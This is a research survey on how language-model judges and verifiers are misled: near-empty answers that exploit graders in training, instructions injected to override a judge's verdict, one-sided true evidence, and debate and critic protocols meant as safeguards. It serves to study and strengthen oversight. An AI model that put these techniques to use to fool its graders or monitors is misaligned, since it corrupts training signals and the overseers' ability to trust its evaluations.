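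Test sets also add uncertainty. With 1,000 test images per class, 95% confidence requires adding about 4.7 percentage points to both error rates. The 5% and 2% above become 9.7% and 6.7%, and the best-case guarantee falls from 0.93 to 0.83. The errors can be even larger if the test images differ from those the judge will meet in use.

For a judge facing a consultant, the soundness error is more directly useful than the precision bound because it estimates how often a hostile selector can obtain a false verdict, and it doesn't depend on κ. But measuring it requires a test adversary at least as capable as the real one, which is difficult when the real one is a stronger model than any available for testing. Training the judge also requires the true answers, as it did in the 2026 pixel experiment.

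The precision guarantee doesn't carry over to debate, where the judge sees both sides' evidence together. Suppose each input is a pair of neighbouring whole numbers, such as 3 and 4, and the class depends on whether the smaller one is odd or even. Seeing only the number 3 doesn't reveal the class, because 3 is the smaller number in the pair 3 and 4 but the larger in the pair 2 and 3. But if the honest debater always reveals the smaller number, the judge can learn to assume this and will always be right, because the opponent can only repeat that number or complete the pair. Someone who later inspected only the honest debater's evidence would still learn nothing about the class.

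### Selecting concepts instead of pixels

The original method works poorly on larger and more varied images. *Neural Concept Verifier* (Turan, Asadulla and colleagues, 2026) therefore has the selectors choose concepts instead of pixels. For photographs, it uses CLIP, a network that scores how well a phrase fits an image. CLIP scores each photograph against 10,000 phrases, and each selector sends the judge 32 of those scores. For CLEVR-Hans, a collection of computer-generated scenes of simple objects, another network supplies the concepts and the selectors send 12.

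The table compares this with selecting pixels and with an ordinary network that sees the whole image.

| Images | Completeness, pixels | Soundness, pixels | Completeness, concepts | Soundness, concepts | Accuracy, ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 15.3% | 96.3% | 83.3% | 99.99% | 81.5% |
| ImageNet | 35.1% | 99.7% | 67.0% | 99.9% | 76.0% |
| COCOLogic | 42.6% | 97.7% | 75.4% | 97.9% | 65.8% |
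| CLEVR-Hans, 3 classes | 96.6% | 99.99% | 98.9% | 100% | 97.9% |
| CLEVR-Hans, 7 classes | 97.6% | 99.9% | 97.9% | 100% | 98.7% |

Soundness means little on its own. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, the pixel judge was almost never fooled, but it named the right class only 15% of the time with honest help. Choosing concepts raised completeness on all five collections without lowering soundness.

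These figures probably overestimate worst-case soundness. The dishonest selector was a small network trained alongside the judge, and Turan and colleagues say that their results apply only to that kind of adversary. Like the classifiers trained against weak pixel attacks, the judge might fail against a stronger adversary, such as a search like Sparse-RS run separately on each image against the finished judge. The figures also cover only adversaries that choose which concepts to show the judge. An adversary that altered the photograph itself could change the concept scores before either selector received them.

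Turan and colleagues don't calculate the precision bound. To apply the two-class theorem, they treat each class as a separate question, such as "coffee mug or not". But if only one image in 1,000 shows a coffee mug, two random images are nearly always both "not", so even uninformative evidence has an average precision of 0.998, and a guarantee of 0.93 would be worthless.

A dishonest selector can't expose a misleading pattern that holds throughout the training data. In one version of CLEVR-Hans, irrelevant attributes such as an object's colour are correlated with a particular class during training but not in the final test. With three classes, the concept judge's accuracy fell from 99.4% on data with the pattern to 94.2% on data without it. When 1% of the training and validation images lacked the pattern, accuracy on data without it rose to 97.1%.

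### Language models that learn to reject

*Bounding Hallucinations* (Deiseroth, Höth and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to language models that answer questions from a supplied document. The model must answer if the document supports an answer and otherwise write "Reject".

Both selectors hide 60% of the sentences. To choose which ones, the program hides one sentence at a time and records how the model's probabilities change. The honest selector then hides the sentences whose removal leaves the correct answer most likely, while the dishonest selector hides those whose removal makes a wrong answer most likely. This needs only one pass per sentence, but like the ranking stage of CornerSearch, it can miss sentences that matter only in combination.

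The model trains on the full document and both shortened versions. On the dishonest version, the training rewards either the correct answer or "Reject", because some of the evidence may remain. Nobody has to write unanswerable questions by hand.

Deiseroth and colleagues trained three models with 1 to 4 billion parameters for 200 steps each. The table gives the range of soundness across the three, counting only questions that a model answers correctly from the full document.

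| Questions | Before training | After ordinary fine-tuning | After training with both selectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD2.0 | 83–92% | 78–84% | 96–98% |
| HotpotQA | 35–51% | 24–28% | 90–92% |
| TriviaQA | 62–95% | 91–95% | 85–93% |

The gain is very large on HotpotQA, which has no unanswerable questions. Ordinary fine-tuning therefore taught the models to answer whatever they were shown, despite instructions to reject unsupported questions. Training with both selectors lowered completeness there to between 90% and 94%, compared with 98% to 99% after ordinary fine-tuning. Accuracy on full documents stayed within three points of ordinary fine-tuning on all three collections. On TriviaQA, however, the method did no better than ordinary fine-tuning for any model, and for one it was seven points worse.

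Deiseroth and colleagues also convert the two error rates into a guaranteed amount of information that the answer draws from the document. They assume that κ and α are both close to 1, arguing that a large κ is unlikely in ordinary question answering and that the dishonest selector is at least as strong as the honest one. Even under those assumptions, some of the reported values don't match their formula. For the 4-billion-parameter model on TriviaQA, they report 0.55 bits with the new training and 0.17 with ordinary fine-tuning. Putting their error rates into the formula gives about 0.44 and 0.55, which reverses the order, so the soundness rates are safer evidence than the bit values.

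The theorem implies that a weak dishonest selector makes the guarantee too generous, because the selector finds fewer of the judge's mistakes and the measured soundness error is therefore too low. In *Bounding Hallucinations*, the German company Aleph Alpha's own later account of further results, Parcalabescu writes instead that a weak selector makes the guarantee "only pessimistic".

Parcalabescu also describes a small test on legal questions about a hydrogen pipeline. Of 100 questions, 22 had no answer in the case file. A 30-billion-parameter model trained with both selectors recognised 20 of those 22 as unanswerable, while the same model without this training recognised 11. Claude Opus 4.8 recognised 16 and the newer Opus 5 only 6. The trained model gave 5 wrong verdicts and Opus 4.8 gave 15, but Opus 4.8 was right more often overall. The trained model must therefore have declined at least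 ten questions that it could have answered. Each model answered each question only once, and the files were naturally incomplete; no adversary had hidden evidence.

Abstaining is harder when the judge has all the evidence but lacks the knowledge to assess it. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), a frozen language model questions another model about its answer and then accepts or rejects the answer. Its verdicts separated reliable from unreliable answers on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, with strong results in chemistry and physics, but they were close to chance on the harder Humanity's Last Exam. Giving a judge the option of a non-committal verdict may not help either, since the fact-checking judges in a later section failed to use theirs.

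## Short additions that change a language model's verdict

A judge can be misled even when it has the correct answer to compare a response with. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found this in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* when one of their training runs collapsed. The judge, a large open model called Qwen2.5-72B, received a question, the correct answer and the response of the model in training, and replied "yes" or "no". The responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and most only announced a solution and then stopped, but the judge kept approving them.

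### Near-empty answers

Zhao and colleagues then tried ten near-empty answers on other judges: a blank space, three punctuation marks, and six stock openings of a solution across four languages. The questions came from five collections, three mathematical and two general. Accepting any of these answers is a mistake, and the false positive rate is the share of questions on which the judge accepts one.

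| Judge | Average rate | Highest rate for one answer on one collection |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| General-Verifier, trained to check answers | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on 160,000 graded answers | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| The same, with 20,000 near-empty answers added | 0.1% | 2.9% |

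Zhao and colleagues report a rate of up to 35% for GPT-4o on punctuation alone. In their detailed results, the 35% came from a blank space on school arithmetic problems, and the highest rate for a visible punctuation mark was 24.4%. OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 4 Sonnet, so these rates describe past judges.

A judge's average acceptance rate across stock openings can hide a serious weakness. General-Verifier accepted one opening on 87% of competition problems and another on 0.1% of the same problems.

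These mistakes seem to happen partly because the judge fills in the missing answer itself. In *AdvJudge-Zero*, Li, Wu and Liu (2025) saw General-Verifier do this with responses that broke off before reaching an answer. The verifier wrote an answer into its own reasoning and then approved the response.

Among Qwen2.5 judges, the smallest model accepted the fewest near-empty answers, but its verdicts agreed with people's barely more than chance would produce. Models with 7 to 14 billion parameters best balanced a low false positive rate with agreement with people. The false positive rate rose again at 32 and 72 billion, so larger judges were not safer.

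Asking the judge to reason step by step and taking the majority of five verdicts lowered the 72-billion-parameter model's average rate from 66.8% to 50.9%, but raised the 7-billion-parameter model's from 12.6% to 40.4%. A judge that reads the same near-empty answer five times tends to repeat the same error, unlike one that votes over different random masks.

Leaving the question out of the judge's prompt helped much more. The larger model's average rate fell from 87.6% to zero on school arithmetic and from 78.7% to 2.8% on harder mathematics. It fell only from 62.3% to 50.1% on one of the general collections, where a judge often needs the question anyway.

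Whether leaving out the question helps depends on the rest of the prompt. Without the question, Qwen2.5-7B accepted each of the ten answers at most 22.2% of the time on every collection. But with a differently worded prompt that also left out the question, the same model accepted one of the ten on 86% of 471 mathematics problems (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026, *Which Loopholes Get Found?*).

### Repairing the judge

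To repair the judge, Zhao and colleagues started with 160,000 existing examples, each containing a question, a correct answer, a response and a verdict. They took 20,000 of the questions, had GPT-4o-mini write new solutions, and kept only the first sentence of each, which usually restates the task. They labelled these sentences "no", checked that none of the ten test answers appeared in the combined set, and trained Qwen2.5-7B on it.

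The repaired judge and GPT-4o agreed equally well with human graders. Both scored 0.90 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so the repair did not make the judge too strict.

Most of the improvement came from the original 160,000 examples, though. Training on those alone cut the average rate from 12.6% to 1.1%, as the table shows. The added examples mainly lowered the highest rate, from 11.5% to 2.9%.

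Even that advantage nearly disappeared on unfamiliar strings. Li, Wu and Liu collected hundreds of other short strings that fool judges and counted a question as a failure if any of them worked. The repaired judge failed on 2.3% to 9.6% of questions, depending on the collection, while the version without the extra examples failed on 2.3% to 10.8%.

Their own fixes had similar limits. They retrained Qwen3-30B on strings that had fooled related models, and its failure rate on strings from other model families fell from 98.3% to 0.4%, but it was 10.3% on a fresh batch of strings. Retraining another judge, Omni-Judge, helped only when the examples covered each of nine kinds of string equally. Its failure rate then fell from 30.4% to 10.0%, but it rose slightly, to 32.3%, when the same strings were sampled naively.

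### Replacing an answer and adding to one

All the rates so far are for strings submitted in place of an answer. Submitting even a short string this way is a large change, since replacing a 100-word wrong solution with one word removes or changes nearly all of its words.

Adding a few words to an otherwise unchanged wrong answer is much closer to a sparse pixel attack. If we treat each inserted word as filling a blank, the L0 distance is the number of words added.

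Li, Wu and Liu measured both cases. The table shows averages over four sets of questions. As before, a question counts as a failure if any string works.

| Judge | String replaces the answer | String follows a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Omni-Judge | 86.3% | 58.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 90.6% | 27.5% |
| Qwen3-30B | 100% | 23.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 100% | 8.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 99.8% | 8.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.6% | 3.5% |
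| Zhao and colleagues' repaired judge | 5.8% | 0% |

With no string added, the judges accepted at most 2% of the wrong answers. A visible wrong answer therefore protects most of these judges from being misled, perhaps because they have no missing answer to fill in.

The figures in the second column could be too low or too high for a real adversary. The strings were chosen for how well they worked as complete answers, whereas the pixel attacks ran a new search for each image. A search for strings that work after a particular wrong answer might succeed more often. The wrong answers were also very simple. Each was a single line that answered some other question.

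Counting an attack as successful if any of hundreds of strings works assumes that the adversary can try them all. On one collection, at least one of the 936 strings fooled Llama 3.3 70B on 99.85% of questions when it replaced the answer, while the most effective single string fooled it on 32.7%. The lower figure is more relevant to an adversary who can submit only once.

Insertions can also change the verdicts of judges that look for unsafe content. In a study covered by Al Masoud and colleagues, inserting emoji into harmful text lowered the detection rate by 12% on average. The effect varied widely between judges, with ShieldLM's detection rate falling from 71.9% to 3.5%.

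### Instructions aimed at the judge

An added sentence can also tell the judge what verdict to give. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, separates these instructive attacks from content attacks, which change the verdict through what the text claims.

Image classifiers don't have this weakness, because their inputs are pixel brightness values and no arrangement of those is a command. A language-model judge receives the developer's instructions and the submitted answer as one stretch of text, and it can do its job only because it follows instructions in text. L0 distance counts ten words of instruction the same as any other ten words, but an instruction that the judge obeys makes all the other items irrelevant, which no single item in the ten-item file could do.

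*LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduces RobustJudge, the broadest evaluation of such attacks. It tests 15 attacks and 8 defenses on 13 judge models, using tasks that include translation, summarization, programming and mathematics. In each task, the adversary starts with a deliberately poor answer and tries either to raise its score or to make the judge prefer it to a good reference answer.

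The strongest attack combined several kinds of instruction. On translation, it succeeded in 94.55% of cases when the judge scored one answer and in 51.06% when the judge compared two.

Comparison is probably safer, but these two rates exaggerate the difference because they count different things. An attack on a comparison succeeds only if the judge picks the worse answer, while an attack on scoring succeeds if the score rises at all after a correction for changes in the answer's quality. That correction can produce a success even when the judge's score hasn't moved. Suppose a judge gives a poor translation 3 out of 10 both before and after the attack, but the inserted text lowers a separate quality measure from 0.50 to 0.45. Subtracting the change in quality (−0.05) from the change in score (0) gives +0.05, which counts as a success. The comparison rate is also flawed, because it includes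 cases the judge would have got wrong without any attack.

An earlier study covered in the survey by Al Masoud and colleagues provides better evidence. It found that phrases as short as four words could push many texts to the maximum score, but were much less effective when the judge compared two texts.

The size of the shift matters as well as its frequency. Across seven attacks, the success rate against GPT-5 was 82.8%, but the average corrected shift was only about 1.2 points on a ten-point scale. For gpt-oss-120B, an open reasoning model, the rate was 92.1% and the shift was 2.6 points. One attack, which tells the judge to disregard its context, shifted gpt-oss-120B's score by 8.6 points. A one-point shift rarely matters if the judge only has to reject very bad work, but it could change the order of a close ranking.

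Judges were easiest to mislead on open-ended tasks. Across three attacks and four judges, the poor answer won an average of 70% to 74% of comparisons on the two kinds of summarization, 35% on translation, and 28% to 31% on logic, mathematics and factual recall.

### The wording of the judge's prompt

The same judge can resist attacks fairly well with one prompt and hardly at all with another. Li, Xu and colleagues compared three widely used prompt templates and a fourth they had optimized for robustness by changing one component at a time. The table shows how often one attack won a comparison on translation. The attack makes it look as if the judge has already finished its task.

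| Judge | Plain template | Arena-Hard | Google Vertex | Optimized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 37.5% | 96.3% | 49.2% | 14.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.7% | 0% | 73.3% | 1.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.0% | 39.2% | 27.5% | 2.5% |
| OpenChat 3.5 | 12.9% | 3.3% | 7.1% | 14.2% |

Arena-Hard is the worst of the four templates for Mistral and the best for Llama, so a template's record with one judge is weak evidence of how it will do with another. The optimized template helped Mistral and Qwen a great deal, but for OpenChat, the model Li, Xu and colleagues had optimized it on, it did worse against this attack than all three existing templates. That result is an exception to their claim that the optimized template consistently outperforms the existing ones.

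Both Arena-Hard and the optimized template instruct the judge to write its own answer before reading the others. This can help against wrong answers that sound convincing. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), a judge that first committed to its own answer accepted only 1.2% of wrong answers in a small audit. Mistral's 96.3% with Arena-Hard suggests that the same step does not protect against text that overrides the judge's instructions.

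### What the defenses cost

RobustJudge also tested eight defenses on translation. Without a defense, attacks succeeded about 60% of the time, or 66% in the runs used to assess the last defense in the table. For the first three defenses, which block suspicious answers, "normal judging kept" is the share of harmless answers they let through. For the others, it measures how little the judge's scores on clean answers change.

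| Defense | Attacks that still succeed | Normal judging kept | Extra model use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block improbable text | 27.7% | 43.3% | Two scoring passes |
| Block text with any improbable passage | 21.7% | 40.0% | One pass per passage, plus one |
| Ask a language model to spot attacks | 27.3% | 66.7% | One call |
| Break words into different tokens | 16.8% | 29.7% | None |
| Mark where the answer begins and ends | 61.1% | 93.4% | None |
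| Repeat the instructions after the answer | 63.8% | 92.2% | None |
| Warn the judge about attacks | 61.8% | 93.0% | None |
| Put the answer in a separate format and filter reserved markers | 59.8% | 84.1% | None |

Simple changes to the prompt had almost no effect. The defenses that stopped many attacks also blocked many harmless answers. Even the best compromise, the language-model detector, blocked a third of them. A developer might accept that rate if a person can review the blocked answers, but probably not if the judge has to process millions of answers.

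These results are also optimistic, because none of the attacks was adapted to the defense it faced. (The section on guarantees for text covers defenses that come with a certificate.)

Filtering out suspicious strings also doesn't protect every judge. Li, Wu and Liu discarded every string containing special markers, role names or words such as "yes" and "answer". This reduced Omni-Judge's failure rate from 30.4% to 1.4%, but Qwen3-30B's only from 98.3% to 94.5%. Qwen3-30B also failed on ordinary phrases, which a filter can't remove without removing parts of legitimate answers.

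Using several different judges looks more promising. An adaptive attack succeeded 73.8% of the time when Gemma 3 4B was the only judge. Maloyan reduced this to 19.3% by replacing Gemma with a majority vote of seven different models. Unlike five readings by one judge, seven models need not share a weakness. But they may share some, since up to 62.6% of attacks that worked on one open model also worked on another. An adversary who knew that several models were voting could look for these shared weaknesses.

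### How current judges compare

Al Masoud and colleagues reviewed 45 studies. The reported effects on judges range from the 12% average fall in detection to success rates of 89% to 99% for injected text optimized against the judge. An average of these effects would not mean much, because some studies measure flipped choices, others higher scores, and others missed detections. The survey also includes attacks that poison a judge's training data or edit its grading rubric, which change the judge or its instructions rather than the evidence.

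In one comparison in the survey, attacks succeeded 50% to 68% of the time against open models and 27% to 44% of the time against GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Those two proprietary models are long superseded, as is GPT-5 from the RobustJudge tests. None of the studies here tested a leading proprietary model released in 2026.

In newer tests of open models, Lyu and colleagues gave judges one string from each of 14 families, including near-empty answers, bare claims to be correct and instructions to the grader, always in place of an answer. Two of the models came out in 2026. Qwen3.8-27B accepted each string on at most 1.5% of the 471 problems. Qwen3.6-35B was almost as strict with 13 of the strings but accepted the other, a single symbol, on 84.7% of the problems. Newer models are clearly better at rejecting the known strings, but a model in training could still find the remaining weakness.

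A judge's size and its accuracy on ordinary answers did not predict whether it had such gaps. xVerify, the most robust judge that Lyu and colleagues trained against, has only half a billion parameters and did not accept any one adversarial answer on more than 0.4% of problems. Another small judge, fine-tuned to check answers, was more accurate on ordinary answers than the model it came from (97.9% against 93.3%), but it accepted the same single symbol on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original.

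*Gaming the Judge* (2026) found a similar mismatch in judges that assess AI agents from the agents' written reasoning and visual evidence of their actions. Most of the judges performed about equally well on unmodified reasoning. Changing the reasoning to describe progress the agent had not made raised GPT-4o's false positive rate by 20 to 30 percentage points, while changes that only made the agent sound more competent typically added 5 to 10. The newer o4-mini and gpt-5-mini were less affected because they relied more on the visual evidence.

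## True but one-sided evidence in text

A judge that checks every sentence in a file can still reach a false verdict, because true sentences can be misleading together. *Lying with Truths* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) defines such evidence as items that are each true when checked alone but together make a false hypothesis look more probable than the true one.

A selector can do more with text than with pixels, because readers infer connections that the sentences don't state. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of posts about the attack on the magazine Charlie Hebdo. The posts placed the police officer Ahmed Merabet near the start of the attack and later reported his death. A language model concluded that he was the first victim, although no post gave the order of the deaths.

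### Leaving out the fact that matters

The simplest way to mislead with true text is to remove the sentence that would settle the question. In *Fact-Saboteurs*, Abdelnabi and Fritz (2022) tried a subtler version on the fact-checking models of the time, which searched Wikipedia for sentences relevant to a claim and then answered "supported", "refuted" or "not enough info". The attack paraphrased up to five of the relevant sentences, keeping for each the paraphrase that a search model ranked least relevant to the claim. The new sentences were fluent and mostly true, but they tended to leave out the fact needed to judge the claim.

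Accuracy fell from 89.0% to 51.0% on supported claims and from 71.2% to 54.3% on refuted ones. Of the changed verdicts, 84% became "not enough info", so the model lost many correct verdicts but didn't often switch to the opposite one. False evidence had a different effect. When Abdelnabi and Fritz kept the original sentences and added two that agreed with a false claim, accuracy on refuted claims fell to 38.4%, and almost none of the changed verdicts were "not enough info".

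Omission probably looks milder here than it would in a consultancy. The attacker could remove evidence but had little to put in its place, because a short Wikipedia passage that refutes a claim seldom contains other true sentences that seem to support the claim. A consultant with a whole book can usually find such sentences.

Shah (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence*, gave two small language models 190 claims in each of four languages, with professional fact-checkers' articles as evidence. One test deleted sentences that closely matched the claim, and another changed details in them. With the full English articles, Llama 3.1 8B answered "refuted" for 80% of the claims. Deleting sentences at the milder of two settings lowered this to 56%, and altering them lowered it to 22%.

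Nearly all the English claims were false, so "refuted" was nearly always the right verdict. The figures don't show whether the model then endorsed the false claims or only declined to decide. (The German figures are harder to use. Shah reports 70.5% accuracy, which is 134 of 190 claims, but only 109 of the German claims carry the label "refuted".)

### True fragments that suggest a false link

A selector who can also arrange and reword true material does much better. Hu and colleagues tested 14 models on 1,090 rumours from six news events on Twitter. A team of models turned truthful reports into short posts that never stated the rumour as fact. The model under test read the posts, wrote its own account of events, and judged whether the posts supported the rumour. On average, proprietary models accepted 74.4% of the rumours and open models accepted 70.3%.

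These rates don't isolate the effect of selecting facts, because the attackers also chose the wording and order. On the Charlie Hebdo rumours, the full procedure succeeded 77.0% of the time, compared with 26.8% for a single model with one prompt, so true reports arranged with less care were far less likely to mislead. Some of the accepted rumours also added little to the posts. In one case, the posts mentioned a lost radar signal and a time stamp of 9:39, and the model accepted that the plane had vanished from radar at 9:39, a much smaller leap than the one about the first victim.

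Rechecking the same posts did not help much. When five copies of a model voted, the majority still accepted 60% to 75% of the rumours, depending on the group of models. Another judge that read the original posts and all five accounts accepted 58% to 70%.

A narrower check worked better, raising accuracy by 5.6 to 29.0 percentage points. A separate classifier looked for any single post that would establish the claim by itself, and the judge received the result before deciding. But a judge that required such a post would also have rejected most claims that were not rumours. When Hu and colleagues used the same procedure to build posts around those claims, the classifier found a post that would establish the claim in only 39% of cases.

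Adding one true sentence can sometimes change a judge's verdict, even when the judge still has all the original evidence. In *The One-Pixel of Reasoning*, Hu, Sun and colleagues (2026) added single sentences to medical abstracts and to program code. In one case, they added a true statement that a program wrote within the limits of its memory buffer. The model had correctly classified the code as vulnerable to HTML injection, a different flaw, but after the addition it classified the code as safe.

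This attack inserts sentences rather than selecting evidence, but it misleads in a similar way by drawing attention to one part of the evidence. When the attacker could try up to ten sentences on each case, the attack reversed an average of 54.9% of correct verdicts by proprietary models and 80.0% of those by open models. On the medical questions, GPT-5.6 Luna changed 59.6% of its correct verdicts when the attacker could try ten sentences, but only 36.6% when the attacker had to commit to one without seeing any response.

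These figures are less alarming for two reasons. In a smaller test with three attempts per case, the attack worked 46.0% of the time, but a neutral restatement of the same evidence also reversed 19.5% of the verdicts, so some verdicts were already unstable. Some of the medical reversals may also have been reasonable, because a real limitation of a study is a good reason to be less certain.

### Judges that see both sides and pick one

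A judge that sees all the evidence can still give an unbalanced verdict. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) gave judges files that contained both sides, with no adversary hiding evidence, and counted how often the judges ignored one side.

The 285 main claims come from AVeriTeC, a collection of real-world claims with evidence that human annotators gathered as questions and answers. A judge can answer "supports", "refutes", "not enough information" or "conflicting". "Conflicting" also covers claims that are literally true but cherry-picked. Of the claims, 150 are labeled "conflicting", including one that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence refutes this for healthy people but adds a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for long periods. A panel of three older models voted "refutes", with an average confidence of 0.96.

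The panel gave a definite verdict on 18.7% of the conflicting claims. Xu then tested four newer judges one at a time. The table shows how often each gave a definite verdict when the label was one of the other two answers.

| Judge | Conflicting evidence, detailed prompt | Conflicting evidence, brief prompt | Too little evidence, detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.3% | 63.3% | 8.6% |
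| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30.0% | 64.4% | 20.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48.0% | 63.1% | 28.6% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 21.3% | 59.3% | 20.0% |

The detailed prompt strongly favours "conflicting". It contains a list of four situations that call for this answer, an instruction not to reduce such cases to "refutes", and three worked examples that all end in "conflicting". The brief prompt contains only the four answers, with a short explanation of each. Most developers probably write something closer to the brief prompt. With that prompt, every judge picked a side on about 60% of the conflicting claims.

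The last column shows that these judges also gave definite verdicts on claims labelled as having too little evidence, though there were only 35 such claims, so the rates are rough. On 250 further claims, which Xu built by joining contradictory versions of Wikipedia sentences, three of the four judges gave definite verdicts more often with too little evidence than with conflicting evidence.

Some of the judges had noticed the conflict, or at least could notice it. In a fresh session, Xu asked them only whether the evidence contained both support and refutation, and required a quotation for each. GPT-5.6 Terra found both sides in 29 of the 44 conflicting claims on which it had given a definite verdict, and Claude Sonnet 5 in 28 of 45. When their definite verdicts had been right, they reported two sides only 7.5% and 11.6% of the time. (The other two judges often failed to find the conflict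 even where they had themselves answered "conflicting", so the test shows little about them.)

None of the repairs that Xu tried came free:

- Asking GPT-5.6 Terra to list the evidence for and against each claim before deciding cut its definite verdicts on conflicting claims from 29.3% to 18.0%. But it also began calling one-sided evidence conflicting more often, 20% of the time instead of 9%. In two thirds of the cases where it still picked a side, its own list included evidence against that side.
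- In 13 of 27 errors by the panel, one model had declined to take a side and the other two outvoted it. Answering "conflicting" whenever any member did so reduced the panel's errors from 18.7% to 10.0%, but its right verdicts on one-sided claims fell from 78% to 67%.
- Confidence hardly helped. The panel's average was 0.90 when it wrongly picked a side and 0.93 when it was right to.

The absolute rates depend on labels that people may dispute. In a trial, two reviewers relabelled 20 of the claims. One thought three should stay unresolved and the other thought two should, but they had none in common. Many careful readers would also say the evidence refutes the claim about face masks. The effect of the prompt is more secure because both versions use the same labels. The finding that two of the judges could quote the evidence they had disregarded is also more secure.

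### Quotation debates

If one-sided evidence misleads a judge, the obvious remedy is to let someone present the other side. The closest text equivalent to revealing pixels is a debate about a passage hidden from the judge. Michael and colleagues held such debates about science-fiction stories, with software marking the quotations that matched the story. Their questions came from QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long stories and articles.

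Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used this set-up in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. After a debate, language-model judges were right 76% of the time and human judges 88%. With neither the passage nor a debate, the models were right 48% of the time and the humans 60%.

In Kenton and colleagues' experiments from the same year, which used language-model judges, debate clearly beat the judge answering alone when the judge lacked the article, but results were mixed on tasks where nothing was hidden. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) conclude that part of the benefit in quotation debates probably comes from fetching evidence rather than checking it better. Fetching evidence still helps a judge facing a selector, because that judge's problem is missing evidence.

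A quotation that matches the text can also mislead. A debater might quote a character's lie word for word, and the mark next to it would correctly show that the quotation matches. The judge then depends on the other debater to quote the line that exposes the lie.

### A critic when nothing is hidden

Elasky and colleagues tested whether a critic helps a judge that can already see the whole problem. A stronger model proposed an answer, and the same model, acting as critic, agreed or disagreed with it and gave reasons. The weaker judge then decided whether the answer was right.

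The table combines the code and logic results with the mathematics results from Elasky and colleagues' later post. It gives macro-F1, which averages how well the judge recognises right answers and how well it recognises wrong ones. A perfect judge scores 1, while a judge that approved everything when 61% of the answers were right would score 0.38.

| Task | Debater / judge | Answer alone | Answer and its defence (consultancy) | Answer and first criticism | Full debate |
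|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
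| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

Debate improved on consultancy in five of the eight rows. The exceptions are both rows with the smallest judge, Qwen3-4B, and the row with the gpt-oss models on code. But consultancy is a weak baseline in mathematics, where a one-sided defence made every judge perform worse than it did when shown the answer alone. Debate clearly improved on the answer alone in only four rows, because the gpt-oss models' gain in mathematics disappears in that comparison.

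How much a judge gains from debate doesn't depend only on how many problems it can solve. Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5% of the logic puzzles by itself and gained a great deal from debate, while gpt-oss-20B solved 59% of the code problems and gained nothing.

Whether a critic helps seems to depend on whether it is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and on whether the judge checks what it says. On code, the critics for gpt-oss-20B and Qwen3-4B were no better than the judges at telling the two apart, and those judges also largely stopped checking. In a review of transcripts with correct verdicts, gpt-oss-20B worked through the answer itself in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. It mostly summarised the criticism instead. The judges that improved with a critic kept checking at least 91% of the time.

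Even those judges may rely too much on the critic. For Qwen3.5-35B on code, recall (the share of cases of a given kind that a judge identifies correctly) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Elasky and colleagues suspect that much of the benefit comes from judges rubber-stamping a critic that classifies better than they do. Wrong criticisms probably cluster on harder problems, which would explain some of the drop, but the safety of a judge that follows its critic still depends on the critic being right.

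Where debate helped on code and logic, nearly all of the benefit came from the first criticism. Judges gave the same verdict with and without the later speeches in 94% to 99% of cases. A criticism on these tasks usually points to something specific that the judge can check immediately, such as an input on which the program fails, and later speeches rarely add anything else to check. On code, a second independent defence of the answer didn't match debate for Qwen3.5-35B, so the gain there came from the criticism and not from the extra text.

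The critic in these experiments was free to agree and was not rewarded for misleading the judge. The results are therefore good evidence about a second opinion, but weaker evidence about an opponent trying to win.

### Can an honest opponent always show the missing item?

The argument for debate as a cure for selection is that when a consultant builds a false case by leaving something out, an honest opponent can show what is missing. This works only if the opponent knows what was left out and has room to present it, and the judge gives it the right weight.

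In a quotation debate, the opponent has read the same passage and will often know the missing line. But it has nothing to quote if the best reply is that the story never mentions something, and it may have made the same mistake as everyone else. In the one-sentence experiments, Hu and colleagues had teams of three models discuss cases after all three had read the misleading sentence. Half of the teams started with the wrong verdict, and 59.5% had it after the discussion. No model was assigned to oppose the others, so this didn't test debate, but it suggests that extra readers of the same misleading file won't reliably correct one another.

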